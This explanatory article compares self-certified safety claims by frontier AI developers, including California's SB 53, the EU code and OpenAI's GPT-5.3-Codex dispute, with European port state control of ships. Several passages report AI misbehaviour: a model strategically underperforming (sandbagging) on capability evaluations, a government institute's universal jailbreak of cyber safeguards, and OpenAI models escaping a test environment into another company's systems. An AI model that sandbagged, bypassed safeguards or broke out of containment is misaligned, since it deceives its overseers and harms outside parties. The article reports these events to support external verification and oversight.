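# External inspection and verification of AI developers' self-certified safety compliance

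## What developers certify about themselves, and what an outside check adds

In an external inspection of an AI developer, people outside the company check what it declares about the safety of its AI systems. The companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, including OpenAI and Anthropic, mostly write their own safety rules, test their own models and announce their own results. Shipping has used a comparable arrangement for decades. Ships carry safety certificates, and the countries whose ports they visit send inspectors aboard to check whether the certificates are true, choosing ships partly by their past record. How much of this could carry over to AI depends first on what developers declare and which parts of it an outsider could check.

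### How a developer certifies itself

Self-certification is a developer's declaration that it meets a safety requirement set by law or by the developer itself. It usually starts with a safety framework, a document in which the company names the dangers it will watch for, sets the levels of capability at which a model counts as dangerous, and lists the safeguards it will apply at each level. The company then tests each new model against those levels. Its own staff decide whether the results and safeguards satisfy the framework, and the company publishes a summary, often called a system card.

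California turned this practice into a legal duty with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and took in more than $500 million in the previous year (the text is reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025)). These companies must write, publish and comply with a framework for dealing with catastrophic risk, which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a type listed in the statute, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model's escape from its developer's control. Each company decides where to set the danger thresholds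 and which safeguards to use for them.

When the company releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part, though it does not have to use any. It also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a non-public summary of the risks from models it uses internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. It may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what it publishes if it keeps the full version for five years. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, but statements made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances are exempt. Only the attorney general can enforce these rules, as the law firm McGuireWoods (2025) notes, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

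*Trust but Verify*, a 2026 report by Ziosi and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes a design in which companies devise their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while public bodies gain the power to verify it. The statute sets out what companies must do in much more detail than how public bodies will verify it. It doesn't require anyone outside the company to rerun a test or open a log before a model goes on sale, and Ziosi and colleagues think California will have to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment.

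The European Union also relies on developers' own accounts of risk. Its AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the European Commission describes as a small number of providers of the most advanced models. The safety and security chapter by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* sets out one way to meet those duties. The duties are binding, but the Code is voluntary, as its chairs stress in a statement that the Future of Life Institute reproduces. According to *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm BCLP, a signatory keeps a framework, carries out an assessment at least every twelve months (sooner if there is doubt about the framework or the company's adherence to it), and sets criteria for which systemic risks it will accept. Before placing a model on the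 market, it gives a Safety and Security Model Report to the AI Office, the Commission's body for general-purpose AI. The developer writes the account in both Europe and California, but a European regulator with its own enforcement powers receives it before release, while Californians get a published summary at release.

### Five kinds of claim

Suppose a fictional developer, Larkfield, sells access to a large model. Larkfield declares that the model in service passed the biological-risk tests in the company's published framework, meaning that its scores stayed below the framework's threshold for a dangerous model. It also declares that all traffic goes through a misuse filter, which is software that reads requests and answers and blocks those that would help someone do harm.

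The declaration is one sentence long, but it bundles together several claims, a claim being a single checkable statement, and it invites the reader to infer a couple more. They run from easy to hard:

| Kind of claim | Larkfield's version | What it takes to check |
|---|---|---|
| A document exists | We published a framework with biological-risk tests in it | A web browser and a dated copy |
| The developer followed a procedure | We ran those tests, as written, on this model | Test logs, model versions, interviews with staff |
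| A safeguard is running | The filter reads all traffic | Access to the live system, and trial requests by every route into it |
| The system has a given property | The model cannot give serious help with a biological weapon | Independent tests strong enough to draw the ability out if it is there |
| The remaining risk is acceptable | We were right to release it | A judgement, by someone entitled to make it |

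Real declarations mix these kinds of claim. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), which accompanied a coding model released in February 2026, contains examples of each. Anyone can see that the card exists. On procedure, OpenAI reports that red-teamers (people who attack a system's safeguards to find weaknesses) spent 3,526 hours on two campaigns, and that it ran only 34 of the 40 problems in a public hacking benchmark because of infrastructure trouble. Outsiders have to take both statements on trust. Someone with access to the timesheets and logs could confirm them fairly easily, and would also see any omissions the company had not disclosed.

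A safety filter can run on every message and still miss a good deal of what it should catch. OpenAI describes a two-stage monitor in which a fast classifier picks out conversations about cybersecurity and a slower reasoning model then decides whether the content is dangerous. The company set the classifier to catch at least 90% of cybersecurity content. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the reasoning model caught 77.8% of the user prompts and 88.8% of the model's answers that it should have caught. A customer therefore can't tell from Larkfield's word "covers" whether the company has promised to check every message or to catch the dangerous ones.

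Claims about a model's properties are difficult to verify for a different reason. One success proves that a model can do something, but repeated failures don't prove that it can't, because the tester may have asked badly. The result also depends on the choice of test, as OpenAI's biology evaluations show. Its models scored below the median expert's 42% on 108 questions about faulty laboratory protocols, but every model beat the median specialist's 22.1% on 350 virology questions. Whether that counts as a pass depends on which test the framework names and which humans it uses for comparison. (OpenAI treats the model as High risk in biology regardless, and applies the corresponding safeguards.) Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, also found that the model sometimes strategically underperformed on questions about its capabilities, for instance in biology or chemistry, which researchers call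 sandbagging. A developer could therefore sincerely report a low score and still be wrong about what its model can do.

Outside testing has already added something here. In about ten hours of manual work, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, built a "universal jailbreak", a technique for getting round the safeguards on many different requests. With up to 200 attempts at each request, it succeeded on about 78% of a set of forbidden cyber tasks. OpenAI's own campaign against its monitor had taken 1,375 hours to find six complete universal jailbreaks. The hours are not directly comparable because the two exercises differed in models and methods, but OpenAI notes that more skilled groups succeeded faster, so who does the testing matters as well as how long they spend on it.

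On acceptable risk, OpenAI judged that the six jailbreaks should not block the release, and that it had "sufficiently minimized" the risk of others coming to light. Someone could accept every number in the card and conclude the opposite, because no instrument measures whether that judgment is right. An outside reviewer can ask to see the reasoning, part of which is in an internal report that OpenAI summarised but did not publish.

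### Evaluation, audit, inspection and certification

People use "evaluation", "audit", "inspection" and "certification" loosely, and a developer can take advantage of this to present a narrow check as a broad one. An evaluation measures what a system does under stated conditions, as the UK institute's jailbreak work did. An audit also covers the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines auditing for the most advanced developers as rigorous third-party verification of their safety and security claims, together with evaluation of their systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. An inspection checks the actual system, records or premises to find out whether a declaration or certificate is true. Certification produces a certificate, which is a statement by a verifier (an outside body that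 checks a developer's claims) that a developer or system met a named standard at a stated time.

At Larkfield, an evaluator would ask the model biological questions. An auditor would ask who chose the questions, who saw the scores and whether anyone had the power to stop the release. An inspector would send forbidden requests through the live service to see whether the filter caught them. A certifier would sign a dated statement based on such work. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes California's law providing for private verifiers with government credentials.

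Brundage and colleagues argue that requiring developers to publish more would not be enough, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. They add that published material rarely gives the exact conditions of a test or shows whether the company softened or withheld bad results. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI developers, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but the argument holds regardless of who makes it. For example, a safeguards report containing details useful to attackers should not be published, but someone other than its author should still read it.

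That reader's work depends heavily on what they are looking for. Honest errors are common and often visible. In the GPT-5.3-Codex card's table of simulated network attacks, only GPT-5.2-Codex passes the Leaked Token scenario, and the overall pass rates below the table agree. In the text that follows, OpenAI credits the pass to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The error has no consequences, and nobody would suspect deceit. A patient reader can catch it because OpenAI printed both the table and the text.

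A developer's records are less likely to reveal deception than a mistake. If Larkfield tested a weaker version of the model, or repeated its tests until one run passed and deleted the rest, its records would look consistent. A second reviewer can catch a mistake, but catching a lie takes evidence that the developer had no chance to prepare. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how much confidence an audit can support. Auditors could rule out materially significant deception only at the highest level, AAL-4, and Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible. The difference between a mistake and a lie also matters legally. Because SB 53 has a good-faith exemption, showing that Larkfield's statement was false would not be enough to show that Larkfield broke the law.

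### When the developer rewrites the standard

A declaration of compliance is only as strong as the standard behind it, which the developer usually writes and can revise. Anthropic introduced version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) reached its second version in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, that revision moved the risk of mass persuasion out of the framework and into other policies. It also placed long-range autonomy, a model's ability to work independently over extended periods, among "research categories" for which OpenAI was still developing tests. One outside reviewer, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found the new structure more sensible but complained that the sections on safeguards named no level of assurance, so that the document "isn't much of a commitment". eWeek's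 *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that by August 2026 OpenAI was preparing another version, after an unreleased model had accessed external systems during internal testing.

Developers need to update their frameworks as models improve, or the frameworks soon become useless, and SB 53 requires a review every year. But a revision can also change what "passed" means. Suppose Larkfield's framework treats a model as dangerous if it answers at least 40% of the biology questions correctly, and the new model scores 45%. If Larkfield raises the threshold to 50%, the same model passes, and the public declaration is literally true.

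SB 53 requires a company that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so for up to a month the version on its website may not be the one in force. A verifier can partly address the problem of changing standards by naming the version and date of the standard in every certificate and comparing each version with the last. However, it cannot say that the new threshold is too lax unless it has a standard that Larkfield did not write.

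### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI launched under the "High" cybersecurity grade in its framework. OpenAI applied the grade as a precaution because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold. Within days, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the company had broken its own rules and therefore California's SB 53. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported the group's allegation that the framework required special safeguards against misalignment (such as a model acting deceptively or sabotaging research) once a model reached High in cybersecurity, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

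OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. In the system card, it had called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require the safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which it believed the model lacked. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, answered that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the launch.

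The two sides hardly disagree about the safeguards. OpenAI wrote in the card that it monitored internal use of the model only after the fact, and that this monitoring would not be adequate for a formal safeguards report on internal deployment. So the case depends on how to read the framework and whether the model had long-range autonomy.

Testing could not readily settle the second question. OpenAI conceded that it had no robust tests or threshold for long-range autonomy and had relied on proxies, backed by the judgement of its internal Safety Advisory Group. Elsewhere in the same card, it reported that the model's cyber results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, had seen the model make progress on hard tasks over tens of hours. These findings don't refute OpenAI, because persistence at one kind of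 task may fall short of the autonomy it had in mind. But without a threshold, an outsider cannot establish whether the model has that autonomy. When asked about the complaint, the California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

The argument resumed in July 2026, after two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. One was the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a more capable unreleased model. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*, reported that the models had apparently operated independently for days. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, asked where the safeguards were now. Critics argued that the models had reached "Critical", the grade at which OpenAI had promised to halt development. OpenAI did not say at the time whether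 they had, but promised a technical report.

Nolan described the framework there as a voluntary commitment, although in February she had written that California law made such commitments binding. Each description is partly right, since OpenAI chose its own commitments while SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes under the statute. OpenAI also publishes a separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers loss of control among other risks, so a verifier would first have to establish which document the law requires OpenAI to follow.

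The Critical grade requires a model to find previously unknown security flaws "of all severity levels". Johnston thought the plain reading went against OpenAI but admitted that the phrase left room for dispute. A verifier with access to the logs could have determined which flaws the models exploited and how severe each one was. But deciding whether those flaws amounted to "all severity levels" would still have fallen to whoever has the authority to interpret the phrase, which so far has mostly been OpenAI.

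## How ports use compliance history to decide which ships to inspect

Governments write the safety rules for ships, so a shipowner can't end a dispute over a rule by explaining what it meant when it wrote the rule, as OpenAI did with its framework. International conventions set requirements for a ship's structure, fire protection, lifeboats, crew training and living conditions. The country that registers the ship, a private certifier, and the country whose port it visits each check whether it meets those requirements.

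### Flag, class and port

A ship's flag state is the country that registers it. The flag state has the main responsibility for applying the conventions to the ship wherever it goes, but delegates much of the technical work to classification societies, private organisations that set technical standards for ships and survey them. A society with a flag state's written authority is called a "recognised organisation" and can issue the certificates that the conventions require. Recognised organisations have a conflict of interest because shipowners pay them.

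This would be enough if every flag state did its job. The European Commission, in its *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2023)271* (2023), said that some flag states willingly let substandard ships operate and that others cannot enforce the rules. Many of the conventions therefore allow port state control, in which a country inspects foreign ships in its own ports, whatever certificates they carry.

European authorities run the scheme under the Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control, or Paris MoU, which took effect in July 1982. An earlier agreement, drawn up in 1978, dealt mainly with crews' living and working conditions and was about to take effect when a huge oil spill fouled the coast of Brittany. According to the Paris MoU's *The Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control*, 27 maritime authorities now belong, covering most of coastal Europe plus Canada, with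 Russia suspended. They record every inspection in a shared database, THETIS, so an inspector in Norway can see what a colleague found in Spain. Inspectors may not have a commercial interest in the ships or the port, or work for the societies that issue the certificates.

### What happens on board

The inspector starts with the ship's papers. BIMCO's *The Inspection Regime on Paris MoU* (2018), a guide from a large shipping association, lists 86 documents and certificates as the minimum to check. The inspector then walks through the bridge, living quarters, decks, cargo area and engine room to see whether the ship's general condition matches its certificates. If the ship is well kept, the inspection may end there.

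If the inspector finds "clear grounds" for believing that the ship, its equipment or its crew falls short of the rules, such as a missing or invalid certificate, the inspector carries out a more detailed inspection, examining the suspect areas in depth and adding others at random. High-risk ships get a third type, the expanded inspection, in which the inspector must check a set list of items for that kind of ship. Some checks are practical tests. The Paris MoU's *Guidelines for PSCOs for the simulated Black Out / Start Emergency Generator* (2016) advise port state control officers on how to simulate a power failure to see whether the emergency generator starts, and note that a terminal may restrict the test around cargo operations.

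Practical tests matter because a ship can have its papers in order even when its equipment doesn't work properly. In autumn 2025 the authorities ran a three-month campaign on ballast water systems, which stop ships from carrying harmful organisms between seas. According to Maritime Professional's *Paris MoU Tackles Fraudulent Certificates* (2026), most ships had the required documents, but inspectors often found faulty systems and crews who did not know the procedures.

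These visits rarely come as a surprise. A ship must announce its arrival 24 hours ahead, or 72 hours ahead if it is due for an expanded inspection, and the authorities publish the questionnaire for each special campaign a month in advance. Owners can also work out from public information when their next inspection is due. A day's notice doesn't help much with a corroded hull, but it gives the crew time to clean the engine room or update the logbook.

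When inspectors find a defect that is clearly hazardous to safety, health or the environment, they can detain the ship until the owner removes the hazard, or let it sail only to a repair yard. The owner pays for the inspection, and filing an appeal does not release the ship.

Repeated detentions lead to a ban from every port in the region. The Memorandum's July 2018 text, reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *1982 Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control* (2019), recommends a ban after a third detention within 24 or 36 months, depending on how bad the flag's record is. The first ban lasts at least three months, the second twelve and the third twenty-four. After the third ban, the ship can return only if it has moved to a flag with a good record and its operating company has the best performance rating; otherwise the ban is permanent. A ship that sails while detained,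 or fails to go to the agreed repair yard, also faces a ban.

### The ship risk profile

The authorities cannot inspect every ship at every call, so they give each one a high, standard or low risk profile. A ship is high risk if it scores five or more points for traits that the authorities associate with risk. It is low risk only if it meets every condition in a separate list. All other ships are standard risk.

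The table shows the criteria and weights from the July 2018 text of the Memorandum. The authorities have amended it since, and the latest changes took effect in July 2025, but the Paris MoU's *Definitions and Abbreviations* (2025) keeps the five-point threshold and the same five risky ship types. The last column shows the scores for an invented ship, the *Marten*.

| Trait | What adds points | Points | What low risk requires | The *Marten* |
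|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship type | Oil tanker, chemical tanker, gas carrier, bulk carrier or passenger ship | 2 | Any type | Bulk carrier: 2 |
| Age | Over 12 years | 1 | Any age | 15 years: 1 |
| Flag | On the black list, graded "medium to high" risk or worse | 2 | On the white list, and audited under the International Maritime Organization's scheme | White list: 0 |
| | On the black list, graded "medium" risk | 1 | | |
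| Classification society | Low or very low performance | 1 | High performance, and recognised by at least one Paris MoU member | High: 0 |
| Company | Low or very low performance | 2 | High performance | Medium: 0 |
| Deficiencies, last 36 months | Nothing | – | No more than five at any inspection, and at least one inspection | Eight at one inspection: 0 |
| Detentions, last 36 months | Two or more | 1 | None | One: 0 |
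| **Total** | | **9 at most** | | **3: standard risk** |

A ship's own record contributes little to its score. Only one of the nine possible points comes from its own detentions. Three come from its type and age, and five from the records of its flag, classification society and company, which it shares with other ships. Its own deficiencies can keep it out of the low-risk group but can't put it in the high-risk one. A new chemical tanker that has never been inspected can therefore be rated high risk if its flag has a poor record and its company has other ships with poor records.

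The authorities recalculate flag performance each year from the previous three calendar years. The method allows for luck. If *N* is the number of inspections of ships under a flag, and *p* the detention rate the authorities are prepared to tolerate, currently 7%, then a flag goes on the black list when its detentions exceed

*Np* + 0.5 + 1.645 × √(*Np*(1 − *p*))

and on the white list when they fall below the same expression with both plus signs changed to minus. In between is a grey list. The square root measures how far the count could stray by chance, and the factor 1.645 sets the confidence level at 95%.

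In the Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), Tunisia stayed on the grey list with 5 detentions in 31 inspections (16%), while Saint Kitts and Nevis went on the black list with 42 in 372 (11%). Tunisia avoided the black list despite its higher rate because a high rate over so few inspections is more likely to be due to chance. The lists omit flags with fewer than 30 inspections, so ships under those flags get no flag points but cannot qualify as low risk either.

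Because the 7% yardstick is fixed, a flag can also have a worse detention rate than average and still make the white list. Panama made the list with detentions at 5.9% of inspections over three years, when the regional average was about 4%. The authorities plan to replace the methods for rating both flags and classification societies in July 2027. According to the Paris MoU's *Information on new RO performance calculation*, a society will then rank as low if its detention rate is at least twice the overall average. A defect will also count against whichever society issued or endorsed the certificate concerned, and inspectors will no longer decide case by case whether the society was to blame.

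### How the company's record is scored

The company here is whoever has taken on responsibility for operating the ship, whether the owner, a manager or a charterer. Its performance joined the risk profile with the regime that began in January 2011, as the UK P&I Club's *New Inspection Regime* (2010) explained to shipowners at the time. The calculation covers every inspection of every ship the company operated over the past 36 months, and it produces two figures:

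- Detention index = detentions ÷ inspections
- Deficiency index = (5 × safety-management deficiencies + all other deficiencies) ÷ inspections

A safety-management deficiency is a breach of the International Safety Management Code, which governs how a company organises safety across its ships. It counts five times as much as, say, a faulty fire door, presumably because bad management can affect the whole fleet.

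The system then compares each index with the regional average. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 802/2010* (2010), which put the formula into EU law, treats a detention index as average if it is within two percentage points of the regional rate. The deficiency index has a similar margin, which the Memorandum expresses as two deficiency points per inspection. The two results combine as follows:

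| | Few deficiencies | Average deficiencies | Many deficiencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Few detentions** | High performance | Medium | Low |
| **Average detentions** | Medium | Medium | Low |
| **Many detentions** | Low | Low | Very low |

A company therefore has to do well on both measures to get the top rating, but doing badly on either one is enough for a low rating. A ban on any of its ships automatically puts its detention index above average for 36 months. A company with no inspections gets a medium rating. The European Maritime Safety Agency publishes the names of companies that have performed poorly for 36 consecutive months, so charterers and insurers can see them.

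### When a ship falls due

The profile determines how long a ship can go between inspections. The Paris MoU's *Selection scheme* sets a window that opens and closes a certain number of months after the last inspection anywhere in the region:

| Risk profile | Port may inspect after | Port must inspect after |
|---|---|---|
| High | 5 months | 6 months |
| Standard | 10 months | 12 months |
| Low | 24 months | 36 months |

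While the window is open, the ship is Priority II and a port may inspect it. Once the window closes, the ship becomes Priority I and the next port it calls at must inspect it, with limited flexibility. Any inspection resets the timing of the window. A low-risk ship can go six times as long as a high-risk one before an inspection becomes compulsory, which gives its owner a commercial reason to keep a clean record.

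Some events raise a ship's priority regardless of when it was last inspected. A ship becomes Priority I at once if it collides or runs aground on the way into port, is accused of an illegal discharge, loses its classification for safety reasons, or cannot be found in the database. Complaints from crew members, reports from harbour pilots and problems with the cargo make it Priority II, and the port authority decides whether to inspect it. These triggers matter because the risk profile is based mostly on past inspections, and a ship can deteriorate quickly between them.

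### A sister ship's detention

The *Marten* has three points and is therefore standard risk. Its company runs eight ships. Over 36 months inspectors have visited the fleet 20 times, detained one ship (the *Marten*) and recorded 60 deficiency points. That gives a detention index of 5% and a deficiency index of 3.0. The annual report's totals for 2023 to 2025 imply regional averages of roughly 4% and 3.6 points. The official averages will differ a little because they leave out inspections with no company number on record. Both company figures fall within the margins, so the company's performance is medium and adds no points to the *Marten*'s score.

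Inspectors last boarded the *Marten* seven months ago. As a standard-risk ship, it won't be due for another three months.

Now a port elsewhere in Europe detains one of the company's other ships and records 12 deficiency points. The fleet has had two detentions in 21 inspections, so its detention index rises to 9.5%, above the average band's upper limit of 6%. Its deficiency index rises to 3.4, which is still average. One bad index is enough to lower the company's rating from medium to low, which adds two points to the profile of every ship it operates.

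The *Marten* now has five points and is high risk. The Paris MoU's *Ship Risk Profile* explains that the system recalculates every profile overnight, and that one ship's inspection can immediately affect others in the same company. Seven months is already past the six-month limit for a high-risk ship. By morning the *Marten* is Priority I, and the next port in the region must inspect it, though nothing aboard has changed. (The inspection would have been of the expanded type in any case, because the *Marten* is an old bulk carrier.)

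There is a good argument for counting a serious failure on one ship against another run by the same company. The company hires the crews, pays for the maintenance and writes the procedures on both, so inspectors can learn something about one ship from a failure on the other. Counting failures this way also stops an owner from keeping a few showpiece ships while neglecting the rest.

The formula is harsh on small companies, however, because unlike the flag formula it makes no allowance for chance and sets no minimum number of inspections. With the regional average at 4%, a single detention puts a company above the 6% line if its fleet has had 16 inspections or fewer. An average company with four ships, each inspected once a year with a 4% chance of detention, has about a 39% chance of at least one detention over three years, and so of a low rating at some point. A company with the same detention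 rate and 200 inspections would need 13 detentions to cross the line, which would happen by chance only about 6% of the time. A low rating is therefore much weaker evidence about a small company than about a large one.

### Does the targeting work?

In 2025 the authorities carried out 16,474 inspections, according to the Paris MoU. They found deficiencies in 60% of inspections, detained 688 ships (4.18% of inspections) and issued 19 bans. The detention rate was 4.03% in 2024 and 2.94% in 2020.

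Past records do seem to predict later ones, at least for flags. Subtracting the 2025 figures from the three-year totals in the annual report gives each flag's record for 2023 and 2024, which can then be set against what happened next:

| Flag | Detentions, 2023–2024 | Detentions, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cameroon | 32 of 103 inspections (31%) | 12 of 35 (34%) |
| Tanzania | 35 of 120 (29%) | 24 of 85 (28%) |
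| Comoros | 38 of 165 (23%) | 21 of 89 (24%) |
| Belize | 26 of 167 (16%) | 9 of 92 (10%) |
| Netherlands | 33 of 1,778 (1.9%) | 13 of 832 (1.6%) |
| Norway | 13 of 1,194 (1.1%) | 10 of 548 (1.8%) |

These differences are too large and too stable to be luck, but they may overstate how well the record predicts a ship's true condition. An inspector who boards a Cameroon-flagged ship knows the flag's reputation and may look harder. High-risk ships also get the most thorough type of inspection, which finds more defects. A much better test would be to inspect a random sample of ships, all in the same way, using inspectors who had not seen the ships' records.

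Flag records also fail to single out most of the ships that are detained. The ten black-listed flags accounted for 5% of inspections in 2025 and 20% of detentions, so their ships warranted extra attention. But 80% of detentions involved ships under other flags, including 30% under Liberia and Panama, which are both on the white list and have enormous fleets.

The points a ship gets for its type correspond poorly to detention rates. General cargo ships get none, although inspectors detained them at 6.8% of inspections, the highest rate of any large category, and they made up 41% of all detentions. Gas carriers get two points, but inspectors detained them at only 1.4% of inspections. The points make more sense as a measure of how much damage an accident would do, since a gas explosion or the sinking of a passenger ship can kill far more people than the loss of a small freighter. If so, the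 score combines the chance that a ship will fail an inspection with the harm it might cause, and a port cannot tell from the total which of the two put the ship on its list.

In *Ship inspection strategies* (2011), Heij, Bijwaard and Knapp propose that authorities consider both a ship's chance of failing inspection and its estimated risk of a future accident when deciding whether to inspect it. Accident risk seems the better target, since the scheme is meant to prevent accidents, but it is harder to estimate because serious accidents are much rarer than detentions.

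Inspections can find unsafe ships without making them safer. In *On the effectiveness of port state control inspections* (2008), Cariou, Mejia and Wolff used Swedish inspection records from 1996 to 2001 and found that ships tended to have fewer deficiencies at their next inspection, as one would expect if owners fix what inspectors find. But some improvement would appear even if owners fixed very little, because a ship inspected on an unusually bad day will usually look better the next time. A fall in recorded deficiencies also doesn't show how many accidents the inspections prevented.

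Comparing detention rates before and after the 2011 reform would not tell us much about the effect of targeting by company. Every ship in the region came under the new rules on the same day, so the region has no untreated group for comparison. The reform also changed which ships inspectors boarded. If it worked as intended, inspectors would board more bad ships and the detention rate would rise, even if the fleet as a whole stayed the same or improved.

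The same ambiguity affects the recent rise. The Paris MoU treats it as a possible sign of falling standards, but found no particular type of defect behind it. Counts of defects also depend on what inspectors are looking for. Recorded ballast water deficiencies rose 65%, from 965 in 2024 to 1,591 in 2025, the year of the special campaign on ballast water. Worse ballast systems are unlikely to account for the whole increase.

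### Changing the name on the papers

Most of the points come from the flag, the society and the company, so an owner can reduce a ship's score by changing them. If the *Marten* had a company with a low rating and flew the flag of the Comoros, which the Paris MoU (2026) grades as very high risk on its black list for July 2026 to July 2027, it would have seven points. If the owner moved it to a flag that is not on the black list, the score would fall to five. If the owner then transferred the ship to a newly formed company with no inspections, which counts as medium, the score would fall to three. The ship would be standard risk again without any repairs.

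Changing a ship's flag to escape a poor record is called flag-hopping. Owners have many legitimate reasons to change flags or managers, so the authorities can't treat every change as evasion. A ship's own detentions stay on its record when it changes flag, but they are worth only one point. A port may also order an extra inspection if a reliable source reports that the ship's true risk traits are worse than the recorded ones, but this depends on someone noticing and reporting the discrepancy. A small register can be particularly attractive because a flag with fewer than 30 inspections in three years cannot be on the black list.

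Some ships claim the flag of a country that never registered them, or carry papers from a registry that no government has authorised. The database then scores the ship under a flag it has no right to fly, and no flag state is responsible for it. Checking a certificate with its issuer doesn't help if the issuer is part of the fraud. At its May 2026 meeting, the Paris MoU's committee, concerned about such ships, began developing guidance on how inspectors should handle them, Maritime Professional reported.

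The most serious gap is ships that never enter a well-inspected port. The shadow fleet, made up largely of old tankers with obscure owners, carries oil from countries under sanctions. A tanker can load in a Russian Baltic port, pass within sight of Denmark and deliver its cargo in Asia without calling at the port of any active member of the Paris MoU. The MoU acknowledges that ships that pass its members' coasts without stopping fall outside its regular system, and that they endanger navigation, their crews and the sea.

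The published figures can't measure the size of this problem. Inspectors detained oil tankers at just 2.7% of inspections in 2025, well below the average for all ships, but they could inspect only the tankers that entered their ports. Owners who expect a tanker to fail have reason to avoid those ports, so the worst tankers may be missing from the record the scheme depends on.

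## Who may certify an AI developer, and what the certificate means

A classification society can certify a ship because a flag state has authorized it to, but AI developers have no equivalent of a flag state. According to a summary on Mondaq, no American state regulated who could audit AI systems until California enacted two laws on the subject in September 2026. The laws let the state approve verifiers but don't require developers to use one.

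Certification begins when a government approves a verifier. A developer then hires the verifier, which examines evidence and issues a report. The law gives the report some effect, and the certificate eventually lapses or is withdrawn. Two earlier proposals would have had private verifiers do this work under government supervision. They differ mainly in why a developer would take part.

### Two designs for private verifiers

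In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a professor who designs legal systems for AI, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose that the government license private companies to regulate AI developers. The government would decide which outcomes it wants, and the regulators would compete to find better and cheaper ways of achieving them. Every developer would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator but could choose which one. The government could revoke the licence of a regulator that failed to achieve the outcomes.

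Hadfield and Clark argue that governments lack the expertise and speed to write detailed technical rules for AI, while companies that regulate themselves aren't accountable to the public. In return for the fees it pays, a developer gets a choice of regulator and, if competition between regulators works, rules that keep up with the technology. Developers have to take part, so they don't need the promise of legal protection as an incentive.

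A developer might choose the regulator that asks the least of it. The government can prevent this only if it can tell a lax regulator from a strict one by results. It could count crashes for self-driving cars, but it would have very little to count for rare catastrophes, so a lax regulator and a strict one might both have spotless records until a catastrophe happened.

Dean Ball, a former White House staffer, proposed voluntary certification in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The government would license private bodies to certify developers that opted in. Certification would protect a developer from tort claims (civil lawsuits for harm) when a customer misused its model and injured someone. The developer would lose this protection if it behaved recklessly or deceitfully.

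How well this works depends on how much developers fear lawsuits. Suppose certification would cost Larkfield, the fictional developer, $5 million a year, and Larkfield estimates a 2% chance each year of losing a $200 million lawsuit over misuse. Its expected loss is $4 million a year, so it has no financial reason to join. If the chance rises to 5%, the expected loss is $10 million and joining makes financial sense. Legal protection is also worth most to the developers most likely to cause harm, so the verifier's standard has to be strict enough to keep them out. If the verifier certifies one of them by mistake, people injured by that developer may have nobody to sue.

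### How SB 813 lost its certificate

California's SB 813, by state senator Jerry McNerney, started out close to Ball's design. Under the original draft (available in the version history in CalMatters' *SB 813*, 2026), the attorney general would designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for renewable three-year periods. These bodies would certify AI models and applications, and decertify any that stopped meeting their requirements. If a certified product injured someone, the court would presume that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise.

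That presumption was weaker than Ball's protection, but it was still dropped. It may have offered less protection than it seems to, since someone who sues for negligence normally has to prove carelessness anyway.

By the summer of 2026, the bill would instead have created a seven-member state commission to write a minimum standard for legal compliance and an advanced one for best practice. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could have the expertise to judge standards for healthcare, finance, infrastructure and every other field that uses AI, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for a 1 July hearing. The legislature then dropped the commission and both standards, so descriptions of the bill from that July don't match the law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September.

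The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), is much more modest. It requires the state's Government Operations Agency to write criteria for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs), private verifiers with state approval, but contains no procedure for certifying a developer or a model. McNerney's office calls the result a voluntary framework in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

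### An audit under California's laws

Suppose that in 2029 Larkfield wants an outsider to confirm that it followed its published framework when it tested a model for biological risk.

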